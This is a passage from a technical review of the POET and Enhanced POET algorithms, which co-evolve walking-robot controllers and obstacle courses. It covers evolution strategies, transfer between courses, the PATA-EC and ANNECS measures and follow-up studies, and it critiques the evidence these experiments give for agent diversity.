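The limits of 50 and 300 can also stall POET. Dharna, Summers and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on flat ground in *Watts*, a software framework with its own version of POET. The agent soon scored above the upper limit there but hardly reached the lower one on more complicated courses. New courses were then either too easy or too hard, so POET stopped adding difficult ones. The problem disappeared when the agents' actions included some randomness. The limits also depend on a score that rises gradually with skill. In a maze game that rewarded agents only for reaching the goal, with limits of 0.1 and 0.9, Dharna and colleagues found that about one in 800 proposed mazes was accepted, and nearly all the others were "too hard".

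### Training an agent on its own course

To improve the agents, Wang and colleagues use evolution strategies (ES), in a version that Tim Salimans and colleagues popularised in 2017. Other learning algorithms would also work. For an agent with weights θ on a course E, one step is:

θ_new = θ + α × (1 / (nσ)) × [E(θ + σε₁) ε₁ + E(θ + σε₂) ε₂ + … + E(θ + σεₙ) εₙ]

The algorithm makes *n* = 512 slightly altered copies of the agent. For each copy, it draws a list of random numbers ε, one per weight, multiplies them by σ and adds them to the weights. E(θ + σε) is the copy's score on the course. The sum multiplies each random change by the score it led to, so the agent moves towards the changes that worked well and away from those that worked badly. The learning rate α determines how far it moves.

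Suppose an agent had a single weight of 0.5, and the algorithm made only two copies, with σ = 0.1 and α = 0.01. One copy has a weight of 0.6 (ε = 1) and scores 120, and the other has 0.4 (ε = −1) and scores 100. The algorithm replaces the scores with ranks so that one extreme score cannot dominate. Here the better copy counts as 0.5 and the worse one as −0.5, so the sum is 0.5 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1. Dividing by *n*σ = 0.2 gives 5, and multiplying by α gives 0.05, so the new weight is 0.55. The implementation also uses Adam, a standard method that adjusts the size of the step for each weight according to its recent steps.

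Both σ and α shrink during training, so the search starts with large changes and ends with small ones. The noise σ starts at 0.1 and falls by 0.1% per step to a minimum of 0.01, which takes about 2,300 steps. The learning rate α starts at 0.01 and falls ten times more slowly, to 0.001. Both start at their initial values on each new course and return to them whenever a course receives an agent from another course.

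The 512 copies are a kind of population, but POET uses them only to decide how to update one agent and then discards them. Training therefore keeps only one agent per niche, so any differences among agents are between niches. Stensby and colleagues' version instead gives each course a population of 192 robots.

### Moving agents between courses

At each transfer round, POET tests each active agent on every other agent's course in two ways. In a direct transfer, the agent tries the course with its existing weights. In a proposal transfer, it first takes one ES step on the new course. With 20 pairs, each course has 38 outside candidates. If the best of them beats the current agent, a copy of it replaces that agent, and the original stays on its own course. If the scores are equal, the current agent stays.

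The extra training step gives an agent a chance to adapt a useful skill to unfamiliar terrain, but it takes a lot of computation. A full transfer round with 20 pairs takes about 195,000 simulated walks, compared with 256,000 for 25 iterations of ordinary training. If transfer rounds come every 25 iterations, they increase the number of simulated walks by about three quarters.

The order of replacement also matters. The published pseudocode goes through the tasks one by one and replaces agents immediately. If agents A and B from the three-agent example started on each other's tasks, a copy of A would overwrite B on task 1. B would be gone by the time the pseudocode reached task 2, so A would stay there, scoring only 2. The agents can swap places only if all the tests come before any replacement. Wang and colleagues probably intended this, because they describe the transfer attempts as independent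 and say they can run in parallel. Dharna and colleagues' published transfer code collects all the new weights before installing any of them, and a rebuild should do the same.

### One course from birth to takeover

The following example uses invented scores and a limit of five pairs. At iteration 3,000 the active courses, from oldest to newest, are flat ground, a course with stumps of up to 0.4, one with gaps of up to 0.8, one with a roughness of 0.5, and one with both stumps of up to 0.4 and a roughness of 0.5. The archive is empty. The agent on the newest course scores 240 there, so that course can be a parent. Four of its children are:

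| Child | Stumps | Gaps | Roughness | Score of the parent's agent | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoother | 0 to 0.2 | None | 0.1 | 310 (too easy) | – |
| With gaps | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.8 | 0.5 | 130 | 0.86 |
| Higher stumps | 0.2 to 0.6 | None | 0.5 | 170 | 0.69 |
| Harder in every way | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.8 | 1.0 | 15 (too hard) | – |

The novelty of the child with gaps is its average distance from the five existing courses. It differs from its parent only in the upper limit for gap width, so the distance between them is 0.8. It differs from flat ground by 0.4 in stump height, 0.8 in gap width and 0.5 in roughness, so its distance from flat ground is √(0.16 + 0.64 + 0.25) ≈ 1.02. The other three distances are 0.94, 0.64 and 0.89, and the average of all five is 0.86.

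Suppose only one child may join the list. The child with gaps ranks first, and all five agents try it. The agent from the gap course scores only 95, because it has never encountered a stump. The parent's agent scores highest, with 136 points after one training step, so it becomes the child's agent. The list now has six pairs, one too many, so POET removes the flat course and its agent and keeps only the course's genes in the archive.

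Over the next 100 iterations, the agent on the new course improves to 185 points and gets stuck. Meanwhile, the agent on the gap course develops a longer stride. In the transfer round at iteration 3,100, the gap agent scores 181 on the new course directly and 189 after one ES step there. The direct transfer would have failed, but the proposal transfer succeeds, and a copy of the gap agent replaces the stuck agent. By iteration 3,150 this copy has reached 206 points, so the course can now produce child courses.

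The takeover improved the score on the new course but made the agents more alike. The gap course and the new course now have closely related agents, and the agent that had spent 100 iterations learning to handle stumps, rough ground and gaps together no longer exists. Its nearest relative is on the parent course and has never trained on a gap.

### What keeps the agents different

Separate niches protect agents most directly, as they did the specialists A and B. The novelty ranking helps by keeping the courses varied, which favors different skills. It affects agents only indirectly, because POET never measures how different they are from one another.

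Removing the oldest pairs first protects new agents, because a course stays on the list however badly its agent does. Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula* that this leaves time to train the agent on a new task and to try many others on it. If one course joined every 150 iterations and the limit was 20 pairs, each course would last 3,000 iterations. But POET removes the oldest pair even if its agent is the only one with some unusual skill. The archive keeps the course's genes for the novelty calculation, but the agent is lost unless a copy of it has already taken over another course.

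Each new course starts with a copy of an existing agent, perhaps after a single training step, so any difference between the two agents has to develop through training. Transfer can undo that difference by replacing an agent that has adapted to a course with a copy of one from another course. An agent that was best everywhere would take over every course, as agent D took both slots. Further training would then separate the copies again only if the courses rewarded different ways of walking.

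## What the POET experiments showed, 2019

Wang and colleagues tested POET on the walker, then ran simpler methods on some of the courses it had created and solved. They also ran POET without transfer. Each of the three main runs took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

### Training directly on the hard courses

The simplest method skips the easier courses. For each target course, the researchers started with a random network and trained it only on that course, using ES, the same algorithm POET uses. They did this five times per course, for up to 16,000 steps each time. David Ha, whose work had popularised the walker task, had trained his agents with ES for half as long. Four of the five targets had a single type of obstacle, and the fifth combined three.

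| Target course | Best ES score in five runs |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Stairs with very large steps | 24.0 |
| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

On all five courses, POET's agents passed the 230 points that count as a solution. The ES agents scored poorly because they stopped when they reached a difficult obstacle. On the course with wide gaps, one agent slowly lowered a foot to the bottom of the first gap and balanced there until the time ran out.

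The reward makes this behaviour hard to unlearn. Crossing a whole course earns roughly 300 points, and a fall loses 100. Suppose an agent freezes at the first gap with 18 points. An altered copy that jumps and falls in ends up with about −82. A copy that clears the first gap, earns another 15 points and falls into the next one ends up with about −67. A copy that eventually falls would have to cover about another third of the course to match the frozen agent's score. ES therefore moves the network away from jumping, although the course can't be solved without it. The random changes also shrink during training, so fewer copies try anything as different as a jump.

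The five runs on each course had different random starts but ended with similar low scores. They settled too early, as did the runs in Mertan and Cheney's soft-robot experiments, but those runs ended with different bodies. Neither similar nor varied outcomes across runs are therefore a reliable sign of a thorough search.

POET avoids the trap because its agents meet small gaps before wide ones, and a jump over a small gap often succeeds. The minimum score of 50 for admitting new courses also helps. All five scores in the table are below it, so POET would not have admitted any of these courses if its best agent had scored no higher.

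ES had already done well on the original Bipedal Walker Hardcore task, which has the same kinds of obstacles in easier forms, so it was not simply a poor choice for this robot. When Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison for Enhanced POET in 2020, they added a second learning algorithm, which also failed on the harder courses.

### A gradual path to the same courses

To give POET a stronger rival, Wang and colleagues built what they call a direct-path curriculum, which also starts with easy courses, beginning on flat ground. Each new course copies the last, except that every obstacle gene has an equal chance of staying the same or rising by one mutation step, until it reaches the target's value. The agent moves on when it scores 200, the score at which a POET course can become a parent. The run ends when the agent solves the target or runs out of training steps.

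For this test, POET generated courses that combined gaps, stumps and rough ground. The researchers graded each solved course by how many of three conditions it met: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4, a maximum gap width of at least 6.0, and a roughness of at least 4.5. The original Hardcore task has values of 2.0, 3.0 and 1.0. Meeting one condition made a course "challenging", two "very challenging", and all three "extremely challenging". After a course first appeared, POET's agents took an average of 638 iterations to solve it if it was challenging, 1,180 if very challenging, and 2,178 if extremely challenging.

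The researchers randomly drew two solved courses from each of the three difficulty levels in each of the three POET runs, for a total of 18 targets. They ran the curriculum five times on each target. It often solved the challenging targets but fell short at the two higher levels, by the widest margin on the extremely challenging courses.

They measured the shortfall as the distance between the target and the closest course that the curriculum had solved. Each gene's difference is first divided by a maximum value (8 for roughness and gap width, 3 for stump height), and the scale runs from 0 to 1:

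distance = √(sum of the five squared differences) / √5

For example, a target might have a roughness of 6.0, gaps of 4.0 to 7.2 and stumps of 1.0 to 2.6, while the curriculum might get as far as a roughness of 4.0, gaps of 2.4 to 5.6 and stumps of 1.0 to 2.0. The five differences are 0.25, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the distance is about 0.19. Even at this distance, the target meets all three conditions for difficulty and the course that the curriculum reached meets none.

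The distances grew significantly from each level to the next. Wang and colleagues also report that the distances differed significantly from zero at every level, including the lowest. This second result is less informative than it seems, because a distance can't be negative and a few failures are enough to raise the average above zero.

The researchers gave the curriculum as many training steps as POET had used on the target and its direct line of ancestors, taking transfers into account. This count leaves out the agents on other branches, although nobody could have known in advance which branches would matter. With 20 active agents, a run of 25,200 iterations takes up to 504,000 training steps, not counting transfers, and the curriculum probably received a small part of that. The comparison is reasonable if all the courses that POET solves are useful, but someone who wants to solve one particular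 course with POET has to do the whole run.

Unlike POET, the curriculum also followed a single path, could only make obstacles larger, and had no other agent to take over if its agent got stuck. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences mattered. The researchers write that the result hints at the limitations of preconceived curricula in general, but they tried only one simple design. In their account for general readers, they go further and present the experiment as validating the hypothesis that "POET or something like it is necessary" to find such solutions, but the failure of one alternative can't establish that.

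### What transfer contributed

The three runs made 18,894, 19,014 and 18,798 attempts to replace the agent on a course with one from another course. The best candidate beat and replaced the agent already there in 53.62%, 49.26% and 48.89% of them. With 20 active courses, that is about one new agent per course every 50 iterations.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that transfers can be frequent without being essential. In 2020, they concluded that many of the replacements had been false positives, partly because the bar for replacing an established agent was so low that it could lose its course because of a brief dip in its score.

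The 2019 POET paper describes one useful transfer in detail. On the flat starting course, the agent learned to move forward on bent knees without standing up fully, and by iteration 400 it scored 298. POET then created a child course with small stumps, where a copy of the kneeling agent scored 207 and often stumbled. Over the next several hundred iterations, the copy learned to stand up and jump over the stumps. At iteration 1,175 it scored 304 on the stump course and 311 when transferred back to the flat course, enough to replace the kneeling agent there. After more training on the flat course, it reached 349 by iteration 2,300, with a faster gait that used less energy.

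To check whether the kneeling agent could have improved as much without transfer, the researchers trained it on the flat course for 3,000 iterations, and it reached a score of 309. The standing agent scored only slightly higher than that when it arrived, so most of the improvement came from further training. The skill of standing came from a harder course and improved performance on an easier one, which could not happen in a curriculum that only moves towards harder courses.

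This is the clearest example of a stepping stone in the 2019 experiments, but it is a single case that the researchers selected. It also shows that transfer can reduce variety. Just before iteration 1,175, the agents on the flat course and the stump course had different gaits. Just after it, the two courses had closely related agents with the same upright gait. The flat course's score rose by 40 points because this gait replaced its original one.

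Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times with transfer switched off to find out whether transfer was essential. None of these runs solved an extremely challenging course, while all three runs with transfer did.

They also compared how much of the space of possible courses each version covered. They drew 1,000 random courses from each of the three difficulty levels and measured the distance from each to the nearest course that POET had created and solved, counting only courses rated challenging or harder. Shorter distances mean better coverage. POET with transfer covered significantly more than POET without it, with a *p*-value below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

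That *p*-value overstates the evidence. It can be so small only if the 3,000 sampled courses count as separate observations, but the solved courses they were compared with came from just three runs of each version. Sampling more courses could make it smaller without any new runs of POET. If each run counted as one observation, the same kind of test could not give a two-sided *p*-value below 0.1, even if all three runs with transfer beat all three without it. The result for the extremely challenging courses is more persuasive, since all three runs with transfer solved such courses and none of the runs without it did.

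The extra training steps and simulated walks in transfer attempts could also explain part of the gap. The researchers do not report giving the runs without transfer additional training to compensate.

Transfer also resets σ, the size of the random changes, to its initial value each time a new agent arrives on a course. If this happens about every 50 iterations, σ usually stays close to that value, whereas without transfer it shrinks to a tenth of it. Larger changes make it easier to leave a local optimum such as standing still, so some of the benefit may come from the resets and not from the new agents' skills. A run that reset σ at the same rate without moving any agents would have separated the effect of the resets from the effect of the skills.

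### Targets chosen after the fact

The comparisons with direct training and with the curriculum have a more basic weakness because they used only courses that POET had already solved, so POET's success rate was 100% before the comparisons began.

Wang and colleagues tested other methods on courses POET had solved, but did not test POET on courses the other methods had solved. They also did not draw up a list of courses beforehand and count how many POET could solve. Choosing targets from one method's successes can make it look better than an equally good method. Suppose methods A and B can each solve a random tenth of a large set of hard courses. On the courses A solved, A's success rate is 100% and B's is about 10%. On the courses B solved, the result is reversed.

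POET strengthens this selection because it generates each course using a process that depends on what the existing agents can do. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) stresses that POET develops agents and courses together, so that at least one of its agents solves each course. It adds that these agents are deterministic, so an agent that has solved its course will solve it every time. The terrain doesn't change either, and *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) points out that POET therefore solves a single terrain for each setting of the genes.

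Wang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that an open-ended algorithm doesn't optimize for any target set in advance, so some analysis after the fact is often unavoidable. They also grant that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular target. Since each course is unique to its run, there is only one POET score to compare with the five ES scores. They therefore use a single-sample t-test to check whether the average ES score is significantly below the POET score, assuming that POET's scores would centre on that number. The difference was significant for all five directly trained targets (*p* < 0.01).

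The test can't show how reliably POET would solve a given course, because nobody knows how much its score would vary. This uncertainty hardly affects the size of the gap between POET and ES, since no ES run came within 190 points of the pass mark, but it does affect what one can conclude from the gap. The courses were chosen after POET had solved them. They are still good evidence that there are courses this small network can learn to cross but that ES does not learn from scratch in 16,000 steps, because one such course would be enough and the experiments supply several. They are poor evidence that POET is generally better at reaching hard tasks, because the comparison leaves out every hard course that POET did not solve.

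This objection applies less to the coverage test, because the researchers drew its sample courses at random from the whole space and not from POET's successes. But they compared POET only with a version of itself without transfer, and they didn't run any agent on the sampled courses. The test can support the claim that transfer helps POET, but it doesn't show how POET compares with other methods.

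The small number of runs limits all of these results. Dharna, Togelius and Soros (2020), in *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents*, wrote that POET's dynamics were "still largely unknown", because the experiments needed so much computation that Wang and colleagues had reported only three runs. Three runs are enough to show that POET can produce very hard courses together with agents that solve them, but they give only a rough idea of how often it will.

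### Varied courses, but what about the agents?

The courses within a single run differed. One run produced a course with large gaps, high stumps and very rough ground, another with widely varying gaps but trivial stumps, and a third with varying stumps but narrow gaps. Wang and colleagues argue that varied courses give agents varied experience, and that the agents therefore learn varied gaits. They support the claim about gaits with examples and videos, but did not measure how much the agents in a run differed in their weights, gaits or skills.

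Agents on varied courses can still be similar, particularly when transfer keeps copying agents from one course to another. About half of all replacement attempts succeeded, but the counts don't show whether the new agent had a different gait or was a close relative of the one it replaced. With a rate that high, the 20 agents could have exchanged useful skills and remained distinct, or one successful family could have spread to most of the courses.

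Coverage doesn't show whether the agents were diverse either. It is calculated from the genes of the solved courses, so it would be the same whether 20 different agents or 20 copies of one agent had solved them. It also considers only the harder part of the space, so a run that solved a wide variety of easy courses would score badly. Each additional solved course can only shorten the distances, so coverage rises with the number of solved courses as well as their variety.

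Jeff Clune, one of POET's creators, wrote in *AI-GAs* (2019) that one can imagine POET creating very different species of solution within one run, but that the walker domain was "too simple to produce tremendous diversity", because its courses could differ only in ruggedness and in the sizes of gaps and obstacles. He expected richer descriptions of environments to lead to more specialised agents. He also expected transfers to be common between similar worlds and absent between very different ones, which would let separate kinds of agent persist.

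The experiments also don't isolate the effect of changing the tasks. The researchers never ran POET with niches and transfer on a fixed set of 20 courses, or with new courses chosen without the novelty ranking. Either version might have kept the agents just as varied. The comparison they did run, with and without transfer, could also have provided more information about diversity. Without transfer, an agent can keep an unusual gait for as long as its course lasts, so this weaker version of POET may well have had more varied agents.

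Researchers directly measured differences between agents only in later versions of POET, such as the one in which Stensby and colleagues also evolved the robots' bodies. Much of the data needed for this was already available in 2019, because each transfer round tests every agent on the other agents' courses. Those results could have shown whether the agents had become alike, with similar scores on every course, or had specialised, with different agents coming first on different courses.

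## Enhanced POET, 2020

Enhanced POET, published by Wang and colleagues in 2020, uses the scores from the transfer tests to decide which new courses are novel. The 2019 system compared the courses' genes instead. That comparison depends on the particular list of genes, so anyone applying POET to another kind of task would have to design a new measure.

The genes could also describe only stumps, gaps and rough ground in regular shapes, so a long run would eventually stop producing new courses. A richer description of terrain would remove this limit, but POET would then have no list of sizes to compare. The researchers therefore changed the novelty measure and the terrain together. They also made the transfer test stricter and proposed a way to count progress.

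### Comparing courses by how agents rank

The new measure treats a course as novel if it changes the order in which the agents finish. An agent that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and comes last on flat ground, but it may come first among high stumps, because the raised leg clears them. Wang and colleagues call the measure PATA-EC, short for Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization. It describes each course in three steps:

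1. Every agent, active or archived, tries the course, which gives a list of scores.
2. The algorithm clips the scores, raising those below a lower limit to that limit and cutting those above an upper limit. A very low score means the agent failed and a very high one means it has little left to learn, so differences beyond the limits don't matter.
3. It replaces the scores with ranks and rescales them to run evenly from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best.

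The distance between two courses is the Euclidean distance between their lists of ranks. This worked better in preliminary tests than distances based on rank correlation. The rest of the novelty calculation is the same as in the 2019 version.

Here are invented scores for five agents on three courses:

| Course | P | Q | R | S | T | Rescaled ranks, P to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 290 | 270 | 250 | 230 | 210 | 0.5, 0.25, 0, −0.25, −0.5 |
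| Low hills | 240 | 200 | 180 | 120 | 90 | 0.5, 0.25, 0, −0.25, −0.5 |
| High stumps | 60 | 80 | 110 | 150 | 190 | −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5 |

The hills are harder than flat ground for everyone, but the order is the same, so the distance between these two courses is 0. The stumps reverse the order, so their distance from either of the other courses is:

√(1² + 0.5² + 0² + 0.5² + 1²) = √2.5 ≈ 1.58

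This is the largest distance possible with five agents. If a course only swapped P and Q, its distance from flat ground would be about 0.35.

The idea of judging a test by the differences it reveals comes from earlier research on coevolution. *Ideal evaluation from coevolution* (de Jong and Pollack, 2004) points out that in many problems nobody can run every test on every candidate, so a search needs a smaller set of tests that still tells different candidates apart. In POET, a new course that ranks the agents in the same order as an existing course reveals no new difference between them, but one that reverses the order puts the agent that was last in first place, which gives POET a reason to keep that agent.

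The measure can detect differences between tasks only if the agents differ. Agents A, B and C from the three-agent example finish in the order A, C, B on task 1 and in the reverse order on task 2, so the two tasks are as far apart as three agents can make them. If all three were copies of one agent, they would tie on every task and all tasks would be at distance 0. Archived agents help here, because a retired agent with an unusual skill can still tell courses apart after its course has left the active list. The 2019 system had kept only a retired course's genes. (A shorter account by Wang and colleagues on Uber's engineering blog mentions only the current agents.)

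Ranks also omit the margin between scores, so an agent that wins by one point gets the same rank as one that wins by 200. A course that calls for a new skill will not look novel if the agents' first poor attempts at it happen to rank them in a familiar order.

To find out how much extra computation this generality requires, Wang and colleagues ran PATA-EC on the 2019 terrain, where they could reasonably expect no measure to beat the gene-based one because they had designed it for that terrain. The general measure produced courses of the same diversity and difficulty but needed 82.4% more computation, with a margin of 7.31 points. They counted computation in training steps, which leaves out the extra test walks that fill the score lists. They also assessed only the courses, so the comparison doesn't show whether ranking by performance made the agents more varied.

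### A stricter test for transfer

In the 2019 version of POET, an agent from another course had to beat the current agent in only one of two tests, before or after a training step. In Enhanced POET, it has to beat the highest of the current agent's last five scores in both tests. One low score is therefore no longer enough for an agent to be replaced, and the algorithm runs the training step only for candidates that pass the first test.

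The new transfer rule saves many simulated walks. With 40 active courses, there are 40 × 39 = 1,560 candidates per transfer round. If each direct test takes one walk and each training step takes 512, the old rule would need about 800,000 walks per round, more than the 512,000 that ordinary training uses in 25 iterations. The new rule needs 1,560 walks for the direct tests, plus 512 for each candidate that passes.

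On the 2019 terrain, the new rule produced courses of similar diversity and difficulty with 79.7% of the computation the old rule used, measured in training steps. The chance that a transfer round replaced the agent on a course fell from 50.44% to 22.31%. Wang and colleagues compare this with 17.9% for the Innovation Engine, the earlier system that evolved images. A version of the test without the training step performed poorly.

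A course now gets a new agent about every 112 iterations, compared with about every 50 before, so each agent has more time to develop on its own course. But the rule also excludes agents that would have been useful after a little training. In the earlier invented example, the agent from the gap course beat the current agent only after a training step, so under the new rule it would fail the direct test and never get that step.

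The researchers didn't report a run on the old terrain that combined the new measure with the new transfer rule. If the two effects multiplied, the combination would need about 45% more computation than the 2019 system.

### Terrain drawn by small networks

Enhanced POET draws its courses with compositional pattern-producing networks (CPPNs), small neural networks that are separate from the ones controlling the walkers. A CPPN takes a horizontal position as input and outputs the height of the ground there, so running it for every position gives a complete course.

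The simplest CPPN connects its input directly to its output, which usually gives flat or sloping ground. Mutations change its weights or add or remove nodes and connections. Each node applies one of five functions, such as a sine or a square. A sine node produces regular waves, and if another node squares the position first, the waves get closer together along the course. As mutations accumulate, the ground can become more irregular.

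The networks evolve through NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which changes both their structure and their weights. NEAT normally protects new structures by grouping similar networks into species, but the researchers switched this off because POET has its own way to preserve diversity. A network that gives one height per position can't produce overhangs or tunnels, although the researchers write that CPPNs can in theory express any possible landscape. *Open-Ended Learning Strategies for Learning Complex Locomotion Skills* later extended the method to three-dimensional ground for more complex robots.

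The courses from a single run varied more than those from the 2019 version, and the walkers learned to cross very jagged ground and to brace for landing after a long fall. Wang and colleagues picked 12 courses from one run to show this variety, starting with flat ground and repeatedly adding the course farthest from those already chosen, as measured by PATA-EC. Because this method favors courses that differ from each other, the 12 show the range of the run rather than its typical courses.

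They also drew a family tree of the first 100 courses in one run. It has several deep branches, whereas in most simulations of evolution one type of agent replaces all the others and leaves a single trunk. But this is a tree of courses, which POET removes by age, so a successful course cannot crowd out the rest in the same way. Agents also move between branches. In the one transfer round the researchers marked on the tree, most successful transfers were between similar courses, as Clune had expected in 2019, but a few were between distant ones. The agents' own family tree could therefore be much less branched than the courses' tree.

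### Direct training and a smoother curriculum

A full run lasted 60,000 iterations with 40 active courses and took about 12 days on 750 processor cores. That is 216,000 core-hours, about three and a half times as many as a 2019 run used.

The researchers then repeated the 2019 comparison against simpler methods. For each of five runs, they listed the solved courses in the order the run had solved them. They took the course with the lowest initial score from each of the first, middle and last 10% of every list, which gave 15 targets.

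They trained agents on each target with ES, which POET itself uses, and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. They chose PPO's settings through a search on three of the targets. Each algorithm trained both directly on the target and through a curriculum that started on flat ground and raised it to the target's full height in steps of 2% of that height. Agents moved up by the same rule as in the 2019 curriculum. Five attempts at each combination of target, algorithm and training method made 300 training runs.

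The researchers set the training budget much as they had for the 2019 curriculum, so it again left out POET's work on other branches.

| Targets | Direct training | Smoothed curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Could solve them | Could solve them |
| Middle | Significantly worse than POET, though PPO solved some | Worse than POET, though PPO solved some |
| Late | Solved none | Significantly worse than POET |

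Wang and colleagues write in the main text that both kinds of training did significantly worse than POET on middle and late targets. But in the appendix they report a significant difference for the curriculum only on the late targets, so the evidence that it did worse on the middle ones is weaker.

The test improves on the 2019 one by adding a second algorithm and sampling every stage of the runs by a fixed rule. The smoother curriculum is a fairer comparison than one that enlarges obstacles at random, since it moves directly toward the target in 50 small steps. But it still has only one path and one agent, and on some courses a half-height version may reward a gait that fails at full height. The choice of targets has the same flaw as in 2019, because all 15 are courses that POET had solved. The experiment also doesn't test whether POET's agents are diverse.

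### Counting new courses that agents solve

To measure whether a run keeps producing new challenges, Wang and colleagues proposed ANNECS, the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved. A course adds one to the count if it meets two conditions:

- When it first appears, it is neither too easy nor too hard for the agents so far, including archived ones.
- An agent in the run eventually solves it.

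Suppose a run creates three courses. A retired agent scores far above the upper limit on the first, so the course is too easy and doesn't count. On the second, the best agent initially scores 130, which is within the limits, and an agent solves the course 900 iterations later, so the count rises by one. The third also starts within the limits but is retired before any agent solves it, so it doesn't count. Because the total can never fall, its rate of growth is what matters.

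In 2019, a course counted as too easy only if an agent scored above 300 on it, but an agent could solve it with 230 points. If those limits still applied, a course that an existing agent already solved with 250 points would count as a new challenge.

The researchers compared Enhanced POET on CPPN terrain with the original system on its own terrain, using the median of five runs for each. Both counts rose at a similar rate at first, but the original system's levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. Enhanced POET's rose almost in a straight line for the full 60,000 iterations, slowing slightly after 30,000. The researchers attribute the plateau to the old terrain running out of new courses, and the slight slowdown to harder courses that needed more training before they could produce children.

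The experiment can't confirm that explanation, because the two systems differed in their novelty measure, transfer rule and terrain. The new measure and transfer rule both work on the old terrain, so a long run using both on that terrain could have isolated the effect of the CPPNs.

*LLM-POET* (Aki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2024) changed only the terrain generator. It used Enhanced POET with soft robots and compared CPPNs with a language model that wrote the courses as text. For each course, the researchers measured how far the POET agent outscored the best of five agents trained there with PPO alone. The average gain was 1.11 ± 0.42 with the language model and 0.83 ± 0.42 with CPPNs. They interpreted this as a sign of more diverse courses, but acknowledged that the uncertainty is high. The two averages also come from different sets of courses, so differences in difficulty could explain the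 gap.

The walkers may also limit a run. Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-ended Learning*, reran Enhanced POET with 20 active courses instead of 40, and its count of solved courses began to grow more slowly after about 13,000 iterations. They attributed the slowdown to the fixed size of the walkers' networks. A version with smaller networks solved far fewer courses, while the count rose steadily in a version whose networks could grow.

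But their best version generally had fewer nodes than the fixed networks it beat, so size can't fully explain its advantage. It also replaced ES with NEAT and kept a population of networks on each course, and either change could have helped. The evidence is weak because each method had only two runs, at 50,000 to 200,000 core-hours each.

The differences in how each version handled transfer are more informative about diversity. The count's growth slowed somewhat when a successful newcomer replaced the whole population on a course, but stayed steady when it replaced only the species most similar to it. Nasir and colleagues suggest that replacing the whole population may destroy useful skills. Versions with random transfer or no transfer did poorly.

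ANNECS does not measure diversity among agents. One family of similar walkers could raise the count just as many different walkers would, by solving a long series of new courses with a little more training for each. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration (2022)* makes the related objection that a process that produces only new mazes could keep raising the count without making its agents more capable in general.

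*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) objects that the count also doesn't check whether a new course is interesting. The paper adds that requirement and has a language model judge it, because a search that optimises a fixed formula for novelty often satisfies the formula while missing its purpose, as *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) argues.

Wang and colleagues expect that even the new terrain will inevitably run out of new courses that the walker can physically cross, because the world is so simple. The ANNECS curve may then go flat. They attribute this limit to the obstacle courses, not the algorithm.

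### Specialists in the score matrix

The best evidence about the agents is a table of scores. Wang and colleagues took the first 80 courses that one run created and solved, and tested each course's agent on all 80. They divided each score by the pass mark of 230 and limited the result to between 0 and 1.

Agents generally did poorly on courses created much later than their own, as one would expect, but they also had limited success on earlier ones. If they had added new skills to old ones as the courses became harder, later agents would have solved nearly all the earlier courses. The researchers conclude that the run produced mostly specialists and no generalist able to solve all or most of the courses.

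This is much stronger evidence of diversity than a collection of varied courses, because it shows that the agents could do different things. The run looks more like the example of agents A and B than the one in which agent D takes over both slots.

However, the matrix covers one run, and the researchers show it only as a greyscale image without a summary number. They didn't make a matrix for the original system or for a version without transfer, so it is unclear whether the 2020 changes made agents more specialised. The agents may also have specialised by memorising their courses. Each agent trained on one fixed stretch of ground, so two agents with almost the same gait could each have learned where to put their feet on their own course and trip on the other's. Testing the agents on slightly altered versions of their own courses would have helped to separate memorisation from a difference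 in skill.

Nasir and colleagues ran a similar test on 80 courses from their version of Enhanced POET and came to a different conclusion. Agents from early in the run did worse, but late agents could handle courses they had never seen. The researchers attribute this to transfer, which exposes agents to more kinds of terrain. Their best version, which replaced only similar species, solved 90% of 60 courses from other methods.

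Halving the number of active courses may have contributed to the difference from the 2020 matrix, but the two groups also scored their tests differently. Nasir and colleagues counted it as a success when agents could cross many courses. That result is ambiguous as evidence of diversity, because agents that can all cross most of the courses have become more alike in what they can do, even if they still walk differently. Neither group compared the agents' gaits.

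## Tests in video games and robot bodies, 2020 to 2023

The most direct measurements of variety among POET's agents come from Stensby and colleagues, who let the walkers' legs evolve along with their controllers. They suspected that new courses might stop the bodies from converging too early. Each body had four leg segments, and the width and length of each segment could differ by up to 75% from the standard robot's. The controller network was the same size as Wang and colleagues'.

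Each course had a population of 192 robots. The algorithm repeatedly drew five robots at random and made the best one a parent. It then mixed the weights and leg sizes of pairs of parents and mutated the children. It also used deterministic crowding, which matched each child with the parent whose legs were most like its own. This gave unusual bodies some protection whatever courses the robots faced.

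Stensby and colleagues compared three task schedules, with ten runs of each:

- One flat course for the whole run.
- A round robin of five courses: flat ground, pits, rough ground, stumps and stairs. A single population spent five generations on each course and then started again. An obstacle course became harder when a robot scored 150 on it.
- POET, with up to 20 courses, new ones every 40 generations and transfers every five. When a transfer succeeded, a copy of one course's entire population replaced another's. To save computation, the researchers left out the transfers that include a training step.

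Every run was limited to 384,000 evaluations. In each evaluation, one robot walked four times, and its fitness was the average of the four scores because scores varied between attempts. This limit allowed 2,000 generations on the flat course and 2,000 in the round robin, or 400 per course. Under POET, all the populations shared the evaluations, so each had fewer generations. The researchers show how the best bodies changed over 880 generations of one POET run, and a run of that length had enough evaluations for an average of only about two populations at a time. They acknowledge that their POET runs did not reach very difficult courses.

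### Which schedule kept bodies varied

Stensby and colleagues measured variety as the average distance between each robot's leg sizes and those of the other robots in its population. Bodies were more varied under POET than under either of the other schedules, both throughout the run and at the end (*p* < 0.01). The round robin produced less variety than a population that never left flat ground.

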